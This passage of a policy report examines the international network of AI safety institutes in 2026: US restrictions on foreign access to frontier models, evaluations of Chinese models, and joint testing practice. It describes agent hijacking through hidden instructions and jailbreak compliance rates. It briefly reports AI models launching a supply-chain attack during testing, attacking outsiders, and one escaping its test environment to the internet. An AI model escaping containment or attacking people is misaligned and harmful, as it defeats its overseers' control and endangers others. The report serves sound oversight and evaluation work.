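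Until spring 2026 the Trump administration mostly wanted American companies to move fast. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the testing agreements that the US center announced that May as a sharp change. The administration had not yet decided how far to go. When one official suggested reviews like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines, colleagues had to back away from the idea, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

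Trump's executive order of 2 June made the reviews voluntary, but on 12 June the government sent Anthropic a compulsory order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter told the company to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*, calls the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

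Anthropic had launched the two models only days before. Fable 5 was on general sale, while Mythos 5 went to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer systems. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reported that the programme included roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries in early June.

Anthropic believed that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. It said officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but some outsiders agreed with it, including Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, who said almost nobody in the cybersecurity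 industry saw a factual basis for the order.

As Anthropic described it, the directive made no exception for allied governments. Read literally, it would have barred most of the UK institute's red team from using the models, but not the American who leads the team.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of security specialists and infrastructure operators. The same day OpenAI announced that it would offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the administration had approved, about 20 at first. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI complied but objected to making such approval a permanent practice.

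The government's role grew in July, although the evidence for this is weaker. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI needed official approval for the lists of partners that could use their restricted models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Both may have been describing the same arrangement, since a company that had lost two products overnight in June would be reluctant to refuse a request described as voluntary in July.

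On 4 August, officials told a handful of technology companies that the framework for reviewing models would stay unpublished, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The executive order refers to releasing models to "trusted partners" after the government's review, but foreign institutes had no public text explaining whether they qualified or how long they might have to wait.

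The UK institute was testing Mythos 5 in July, weeks after an order had barred all foreigners from the model. During those tests, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which AISI (2026) investigated in October.

### Mythos 5.1 and the request of September

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only. Its safeguards are looser than those on the company's public models because its users work in security and the life sciences. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to the UK institute while giving similar American organisations access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations". Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners as quickly as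 possible.

The Cabinet Office replied only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, acknowledged that it had not had access to the model.

The UK institute tested Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, in the same week. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for its cyber capability and released it on 3 September. The danger of Mythos 5.1 therefore cannot by itself explain why that model stayed in the United States. Either US officials had already finished with Astra or they were not yet treating the two companies alike.

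On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from the UK institute until the US government had tested them (summarised in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A senior administration official gave Politico a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", and described the practice as "our policy with every new frontier model".

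Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Trump met Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, in New York on the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had kept from the institute within a month. Neither company had confirmed this.

No official confirmed the request on the record. Politico had two sources, a person familiar with the matter and the senior official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story. An unnamed British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The White House very likely did make the request, because people in both governments gave matching accounts to different news organisations.

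It is less certain that the request explains the case of Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House's order prompted Anthropic to restrict the model, and Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) gives the same sequence. But Anthropic withheld the model more than three weeks before anyone reported a request, so the two articles can be right only if the White House had already asked by then. The senior official's talk of a standing policy and Anthropic's remark about working with the US government make that plausible, but the test of Astra counts against it. Anthropic might instead have acted on its own, expecting trouble after the directive in June.

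The stated reason has some merit. If a model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, every extra organisation that holds it early adds to the risk of a leak or an accident, and a government might reasonably want to repair its own systems first. US officials could also have pointed to the UK institute's July accident, in which models under test attacked people outside the experiment. But Anthropic and OpenAI put their newest models on general sale that same week, before the request became public. This weakens a purely security-based argument, because withholding a public model from government testers protects nobody. There may also have been a political motive. Kommersant notes that Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

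The request reportedly came from a White House office, not from the US center, which is the UK institute's counterpart in the network. The two bodies have had a joint testing agreement since April 2024, but it does not seem to have helped.

### How Britain got its access back

The British government responded with diplomacy. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, privately lobbied the administration, according to a *Telegraph* report that Butcher summarises. Burnham promised at the UN to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek common safety standards.

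Ministers did not threaten to make access compulsory, and the government had no bill ready that would have given the institute a right to see a model. According to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Narayan told an event at the Labour conference that the government would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan was talking about calls to legislate against superintelligence, which the minister thought British copyright law and a shortage of data centres already prevented. A lawyer quoted by Breese thought the minister was overstating the law.

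On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, interprets the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had told developers to report security incidents. Trump's representatives and both companies did not immediately comment to Reuters, so the reversal had no more public confirmation than the request. In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri treated it as settled that access had returned after 17 days.

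That figure is measured from Politico's report because nobody has published the date of the request. For Mythos 5.1, 40 days passed between launch and reversal, and it isn't clear whether the institute received that model afterwards. Losing even 17 days is serious for a body whose testing is timed to release dates.

Narayan then announced changes to a cybersecurity bill that would require operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, to report AI-related breaches. This requirement would not help the UK institute if an American developer withheld its next model.

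### What the other members obtained

In April, before the dispute, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to get it for safety testing, according to The Star. The institutes of Japan, Korea, Canada, Australia, France and Singapore therefore did not have it then, and neither did the EU AI Office. Anthropic did not necessarily refuse them all, since some may never have asked.

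Axios reported that by mid-May some European governments were seeking access to models like Mythos for their own security tests, but it did not name the countries. The European Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The UK institute had published its own findings on the model seven weeks earlier. The directive of 12 June named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so on paper it did not affect the European agreement. It is not publicly known whether the Commission's staff went on to run tests under the agreement.

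The EU's case also shows that the term "pre-deployment" has become imprecise. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, but companies in Project Glasswing were using it. An agency that received the model in June would be testing it before general release but well after those companies had started using it.

Korea signed more agreements with developers in 2026 than any member except Britain and the United States, but none includes a public promise of access to a model before release. Anthropic signed with the Korean science ministry six days after the American directive. By then it had switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, so it could not have offered Korea either model that week. Singapore's agreement with Microsoft commits the two sides only to exploring ways to test.

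Japan, Canada, Australia and France have no publicly known early access to American frontier models, though their governments have reason to want it. Jones reports that Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called Mythos "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers". Breese writes that reports emerged in September and early October of AI agents from American laboratories carrying out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States.

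Some private companies may have had better access to the model than some of these institutes. By early June, Project Glasswing had partners in more than 15 countries, and a bank or utility among them could have been using a model that its own government's testers had never seen. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which chose those partners to repair software, not to judge the model. Still, the people in a member country who know most about the model's abilities may work for a local firm.

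| Member | Early access in 2026 | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Reviews of new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Voluntary on paper, with export controls in reserve |
| United Kingdom | Mythos Preview, Fable 5 before launch, and Astra in the week of its release, but not Mythos 5.1 before launch | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft |
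| European Union | Agreement with Anthropic on Mythos, confirmed on 1 June | Voluntary in June, with legal powers over models on the EU market since 2 August |
| Korea | None publicly known | Voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on methods and tests |
| Singapore | None publicly known | Agreement with Microsoft to explore ways of testing |
| Japan, Canada, Australia, France | None publicly known | No public agreement on early access |
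| Kenya | None publicly known | No institute when it joined |

Reuters describes the British reversal as permission for developers to give early access to the British government, and there is no sign that the administration extended it to the rest of the network. A Japanese or Canadian institute that was promised access would presumably still have to wait for the American review, or for its own minister to negotiate an exception.

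### Does the host country control the network's testing?

The events of 2026 support the claim that the American government can decide when, and perhaps whether, foreign institutes see the strongest American models before release, but not the broader claim that it controls what the network can do.

The reversal is weak evidence against even that narrower claim. Britain got its access back in only 17 days, which suggests that Washington found the restriction harmful to its own interests or not worth a quarrel. But the same administration made both decisions, and British officials could only try to persuade it. They also had unusual advantages, since the UK institute is the best-funded member, the companies already relied on its tests, and the prime minister had met Trump in the week of the dispute. Kenya or Australia could not count on the same result.

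The companies' own interests offer more protection. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by pointing out that the UK institute, the US government, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before launch. A foreign government's verdict is valuable to a company that is accusing its own government of overreacting. Developers also get free expert work.

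Yet Anthropic and OpenAI did not object to the September request, according to Politico as relayed by Kommersant. No law required them to agree. The June directive was probably a large part of why Anthropic did not object, because it had just shown the company that the government could take its products off the market in one evening. OpenAI had seen this happen to a competitor. Companies want foreign testing, but evidently not enough to risk a confrontation with Washington.

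A legal right to access would have helped in only some of these cases. The EU could demand to examine Opus 5.5 if Anthropic sells it in Europe. It would have a weaker claim to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations and the AI Act's duties apply mainly to models on the European market. The Commission could argue that Anthropic's internal use of such a model brings it under the Act, but that argument is untested. A British law modelled on the EU's would have the same weakness, and would probably not have covered the model that Britain most wanted to see in September.

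Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, Alphabet. Politico's report named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the White House's request. According to Butcher, however, the *Telegraph* listed Google DeepMind's models among those to which the UK institute regained access. If that is right, a London laboratory was withholding its models from the British government because of a request from Washington. If the *Telegraph* was merely listing the institute's usual partners, British testers may have had DeepMind's models throughout.

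Britain has some potential leverage over DeepMind, since Parliament could pass laws that bind a company with its offices and much of its staff in London. Using that leverage would be awkward because a law aimed at developers located in Britain would burden the country's only frontier laboratory and leave OpenAI and Anthropic untouched. Despite being based in London, DeepMind has also signed a testing agreement with the US center.

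Foreign institutes can also test a model after its release, and no one in Washington can easily stop them once the model is on general sale. Much of the network's work needs no early access, because institutes can develop testing methods on any capable model. Later tests are still useful because institutes can warn hospitals and power companies about attacks that the model makes easier, and the developer can strengthen the model's safeguards after launch.

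Once a model is out, a test can no longer delay its release, even if the model is dangerous, and attackers could already have used any flaw the test finds. The testers may also have less access. An ordinary customer sees only the model's replies, with all the safeguards on, and the company may suspend an account that keeps asking for help with weapons. Developers can agree to relax these limits for the institutes' pre-release tests.

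An institute without early access can wait to test a model until its public release, but developers do not release every model publicly. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 only to selected partners, so an institute that was not among them had no public release to wait for.

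## Why do some institutes test rival nations' models?

An institute needs nobody's permission to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download one and run it. Chinese companies made the strongest open-weight models in 2026, and the American and British institutes both tested them. The Trump administration had told the US center to measure American AI against its rivals. The UK institute wanted to know how long defenders had before open-weight models matched the hacking skills of the best closed models, since attackers can run open-weight models without safeguards.

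### The order to study Chinese models

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick instructed the center to assess "adversary" systems. In July the White House gave it similar tasks in its AI Action Plan, including assessing the abilities and security flaws of adversaries' systems and the adoption of foreign ones. In a passage that Khanna quotes, the White House also told the center to study frontier models from China and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of them "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The words "as appropriate" allow officials to withhold results.

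Lutnick presented the first evaluation, in September 2025, as a contest. In the announcement by the center, then called CAISI, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". "Foreign" covers more than Chinese models, since companies in France, Korea and other member countries also build them.

The center pursued the same mission in the network. When the members published shared advice on testing in February 2026, CAISI's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) explained that the center takes part to promote innovation, reflect "American values" and "counter authoritarian influence". The center also promised to keep advocating for US interests there.

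### Five evaluations

The center published five evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, including one of Kimi K3 that it carried out with the UK institute.

| Published | Chinese model | Main comparison | Result on ability | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks | Cost, security, censorship, adoption |
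| 12 December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, DeepSeek's models | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Censorship, adoption |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind | Cost |
| 17 July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Security, safeguards |
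| 23 July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Unnamed American models, GLM-5.2 | 32% on a hacking benchmark, against 76% and 24% | Safeguards |

The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025 was the broadest. The center used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models), some of which it had helped to build. The most alarming results concerned security. In "agent hijacking", an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than agents running on the leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

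CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking were more mixed. The model solved 40% of the tasks on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. But it slightly beat GPT-5 on one set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 93.1% to GPT-5's 91.8%. In its first month, people downloaded it from Hugging Face a tenth as often as they had downloaded DeepSeek R1 in the same period.

In 2026 the center began to express the gap in months, using item response theory, a method from school testing. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, giving each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. The center estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract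 reasoning and mathematics.

On the center's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so if V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance. To estimate how far V4 lagged behind American models, the center looked for an older one of similar ability and found GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

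The eight-month figure is an average across subjects, some where V4 had caught up and others where it was much further behind. V4 got 97% on one mathematics benchmark, where Opus 4.6 got 92%, but only 32% on the center's hardest hacking challenges, where GPT-5.5 got 71%.

### Disputes over the comparisons

DeepSeek reported that V4 performed as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) traced the disagreement to benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out of its report. On one of these, PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

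The center built PortBench and has not published the tasks, so DeepSeek cannot check the result. Keeping the tasks secret is useful because it prevents developers from training models on them. The center also said that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not picked them by their results. To rule out a faulty set-up, it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test. This is a fairly strong reply to the charge that it chose benchmarks to suit its conclusion, though outsiders still have to take the center's word on PortBench.

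The center's claims about cost were weaker at first. In September 2025 its headline claim was that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. It based this on one American model, which cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In May 2026 the center chose American models for comparison by a stated rule, excluding those that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

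That rule deliberately excluded the expensive American models from the comparison. The UK institute compared the prices of models with similar hacking skill and found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per hacking task, while V4 cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. The American figure is more useful to a company looking for the cheapest adequate model, while the British one is more useful for judging how much V4 saves an attacker who might otherwise have paid for a leading closed model.

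The safeguard settings deserve more criticism than they have received. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the center switched off the outer safeguards of American models when measuring their ability, so that refusals would not hide what they could do. When measuring safety, it switched the safeguards back on, including the filters that developers run around a model. GLM-5.2 ran from downloaded weights on the center's own servers, so it would have lacked any filters that Z.ai adds to its commercial service. The center acknowledged that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results.

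Each setting suits the question it was used to answer, but a reader who combines the results will imagine an American model as capable as the unguarded version and as safe as the guarded one, a combination no ordinary customer can get. The center's best defence is that anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals, so Z.ai's filters would not stop a determined attacker.

GLM-5.2 also did better on security than DeepSeek's models had. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most openly malicious questions about hacking. But it never refused when the center gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks for no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

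### The missing censorship results

The center reported on censorship twice. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. In December it found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points when questioned in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The question set had grown in between, so the two results do not show a trend.

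The three evaluations of 2026 contain no censorship results, although the Action Plan had directed the center to study censorship in Chinese models. In August Khanna asked Lutnick to say by 1 September whether the center would test future models for propaganda. Partners in the network may not mind the lack of censorship results much. A computer can check whether a model has solved a hacking task, but scoring a model on propaganda requires a list of which statements are propaganda. An institute in a country that trades heavily with China might not want to endorse such a list.

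### The UK institute's question

UK AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* on 17 July 2026, the day the center released its findings on GLM-5.2. The institute chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each, when it came out, was a candidate for the open-weight model most capable at hacking. The study never mentions China. It begins with the benefits of open weights, such as privacy and lower cost, and notes that the institute's own research on model transparency depends on open weights.

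The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, ranging from novice level to the level of an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. The testers then ran each model ten times on the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, while V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. In the institute's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

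This gap is the time defenders have to prepare. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the model or ban a user, and anyone with the weights can often remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, concludes that the "controllable frontier" and the openly available one are moving closer together. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest in the argument, but the British measurements support his conclusion.

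The institute said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly because it had not tried hard to draw more ability out of them. It considered the network simulations weaker evidence because it had few of them. It also warned that it could not predict from these results whether open models would reproduce the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The British and American findings agree where they overlap. Using different sets of tasks, both bodies found GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 equally capable at hacking. Their figures for DeepSeek V4, five months and eight months, differ less than they appear to, because the American figure covers five subjects and the British one covers only hacking.

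### A week on Kimi K3

The two institutes combined these approaches for Kimi K3. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes ran only selected tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before the planned date for the weights. An open-weight model is therefore easy to test only after its developer releases the weights.

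The main benchmark was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

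Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name the American models. Six days earlier, the center had named them in its GLM-5.2 assessment. The June order to pause public reports on models under review may explain the change. Without the models' names and release dates, outsiders cannot express the gap in months or repeat the comparison exactly.

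Some American policy analysts want much faster tests. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) argues against both banning Chinese models and ignoring them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release and coordinate a response with allies, according to a Chinese translation of its *Red Lines* report in the magazine *Wenhua Zongheng*. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2. Its one-week assessment of Kimi K3 was only preliminary, with a wide margin of error because it used a single benchmark. A 72-hour assessment would give allies even less evidence to act on.

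### Can partners use the results?

Among the members, only the UK and the US appear to have published their own evaluations of Chinese models. Korea's list of tested models gives no scores, and Japan's institute lists no tests of named models. The EU AI Office could examine a Chinese model on the European market under the same powers it has over American ones, but it has not announced such a case. In November 2026, the chairs of two US House committees recommended working with allies on Chinese models and warned that ordinary evaluations may miss some of the risks (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

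A foreign institute has reasons to be wary of American results. The center's minister uses them to promote American products, and the center's stated purpose in the network includes advancing American interests. Since the June order, its known published assessments have been of Chinese models. Partners therefore learn more from the center about models they can download themselves than about the closed American models they cannot get. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 also includes an American chart that plots US models against Chinese ones, a framing the UK institute had avoided in its own study a week earlier.

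Working with the center could also strain a government's relations with China. Chinese state media already present American scrutiny as hostility. When the US Treasury secretary threatened sanctions in July over claims that Chinese companies had copied American models, a researcher quoted in Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) said such moves would complicate technological cooperation. The researcher was objecting to sanctions, not to the center's tests, but a government that endorsed those tests might face similar criticism.

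The measurements have withstood scrutiny better than the press releases. The center published results that did not help the American case, including V4's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai that raised GLM-5.2's scores by 5 to 10%. It also published its computing set-up and ran some tests in Inspect, the British software that other institutes use. A sceptical partner can download the same weights and repeat the public tests.

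Open-weight models are well suited to joint work because, once the weights are public, the White House cannot ask a developer to hold the model back, and institutes can study its inner workings without negotiating for access.

Smaller members would still need powerful computers and would have to contain the models they test. According to Khanna, Kimi K3 escaped from an outside tester's environment in August and reached the open internet.

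The network could avoid much of the political difficulty by choosing models for their openness and ability, as the UK institute did, and by including American ones. The center itself used gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, as a comparison in 2025. But members would learn little from these tests about new dangers at the frontier, because closed models reach a given level of hacking skill four to seven months earlier than open ones, according to the British measurements.

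## What have the members managed to do jointly?

The network's members have agreed on principles for testing AI, written shared advice for testers and run three joint tests of publicly released models. They published the most recent of these tests in July 2025. Since then, some members have tested models in pairs, while the network as a whole has produced guidance. The network has never announced a joint test of an unreleased model, and its members have no arrangement for relying on one another's results.

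The table lists the possible joint activities, starting with the least demanding.

| Joint activity | What a member needs | Who has done it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on principles | A delegate and its government's approval | The whole network |
| Sharing methods | Staff who know testing well enough to write about it | The whole network |
| Testing a public model | Testers, computing time and, for some tests, native speakers | The network, three times |
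| Testing an unreleased model | A developer's consent, secure systems and staff free at short notice | The UK and the US |
| Sharing confidential results | The legal right to pass them on, and trust in the recipient | The UK and the US |
| Accepting each other's findings | Comparable tests and a government willing to rely on a foreign one | No known case |
| Acting together on a risk | Some power over a developer or a market | No known case |

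### Agreeing on principles

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination from collaboration. Governments coordinate when they recognise shared views or pursue the same goals separately, as they do when they sign a summit statement and as the network's members did when they agreed on principles. They collaborate when they do the work together, as the British and American institutes did when they began joint testing.

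In December 2025 the US center hosted the members in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, for discussions with researchers and companies. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published the points on which members agreed. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before they run it;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test;
- choose settings that suit the purpose, such as measuring a model's best performance or its ordinary use;
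- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- estimate uncertainty and make tests resemble real use;
- consider different languages and cultures.

The members also left five questions open: whether every test should start from a "risk model" (a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm), what testers with little money or time should do first, which details testers should keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

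Few testers would object to any of the eight points. The question about secrecy matters most for joint work, because institutes cannot easily run the same test of a dangerous ability until they know which details they may share. The US center, then called CAISI, described the consensus as "preliminary" and said it reflected many of the center's own efforts, including its draft guidance on automated tests.

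The members could agree without legal powers, computing resources or access to models, so the EU AI Office could take part on the same terms as the voluntary testers, and Kenya on the same terms as the UK.

### Sharing methods

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, when members met in Seoul in July 2026. It is about 20 pages long and is written for "third-party evaluators", meaning testers independent of the developer. Almost all its advice takes the form "evaluators should". It has no penalties, no reporting duty and no procedure for checking whether anyone, including the members, follows it.

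The advice includes dividing a benchmark's questions into three sets. Testers use the first, of perhaps two to five questions, to see how the model behaves. They use the second, usually 70–80% of the questions, to adjust prompts and settings until the model performs as well as it can. They keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score and do not look at those questions beforehand.

With a benchmark of 200 questions, for example, a tester might explore with 4, tune on 150 and report the score on the last 46. That score would be imprecise, with a standard error of about seven percentage points if the model got half of the 46 right. According to a footnote, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the number of questions in each set usually matters more.

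Under other recommendations, testers should keep full logs and note the model's version, provider and every setting. They should compare an automated grader's marks with human judgements on a sample, and check whether models cheat or recognise that they are being tested. They should also record whether a model's safeguards were on or off and justify the choice. The US center's switching of safeguards in its GLM-5.2 assessment met that standard because the center explained it.

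The document's scope is narrow. It covers automated evaluations, in which a computer grades the answers, and assumes that testers will use existing tests. It leaves out how to build a test and how to interpret the results. It also excludes:

- red teaming;
- the special problems of testing agents;
- assessments that need experts in a field;
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do;
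- studies of how much a model helps people;
- open-world evaluations, a newer approach to measuring frontier models.

Much of what the UK institute does in the second and third tiers of its testing is on that list. The document is therefore more useful to a new testing company than to the network's strongest members, who had already published more detailed advice. It repeatedly refers readers to the American draft guidance and British blog posts for details.

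One footnote mentions a stricter European standard, the requirement in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI that evaluations be valid and reproducible. Companies that sign the code accept this requirement under the EU's own system, so the network adds no further obligation.

The members have begun to answer the questions they left open. According to the AI Security Institute, three institutes each wrote a paper on one of them. Singapore's institute discussed how to test whole systems. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible while withholding hazardous test data and details of successful jailbreaks. France's advised testers with few resources to first establish which decision their work would inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those found something.

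Each of these papers came from a single institute, and the shared document still leaves some of the same matters open, including whether a version of a test that uses less computing counts as good practice. That question matters most to the members with the smallest budgets.

### Three tests of public models

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint test, a pilot in October and November 2024, with input from the other members. The aim was to learn how to test jointly. The three institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B and met weekly to compare their work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy to separate good models from each other.

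One of those two benchmarks, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their scores differed by more than five percentage points. They shared their code and logs and found that the scores differed because their programs extracted the final answer from the model's reply in different ways and allowed replies of different lengths. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

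On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The American team spent longer on its prompt, and the model scored 82.7 with it, compared with 77.5 with Singapore's and 73.3 with the UK's. The gap did not come from a mistake, so sharing code could explain it but not remove it. A government that received only one of these scores would not know how much of it came from the model and how much from the testers' effort.

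Members presented the second exercise, which had two strands, in Paris in February 2025. In one strand, Singapore and Japan led tests of how well safeguards work in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members produced over 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore then used them to test two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged the answers, and speakers of each language checked its judgements.

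Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. The more useful finding was that the automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In the most common kind of disagreement, a model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. In one example, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named person. The judge approved a reply that gave practical details along with some warnings, but the human reviewer did not.

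National law also complicated the test. Canada's reviewers found that some prompts about copyright made no sense in their country, where T. S. Eliot's poems had been out of copyright since 2016. The correct answers to a shared test can therefore differ between member countries.

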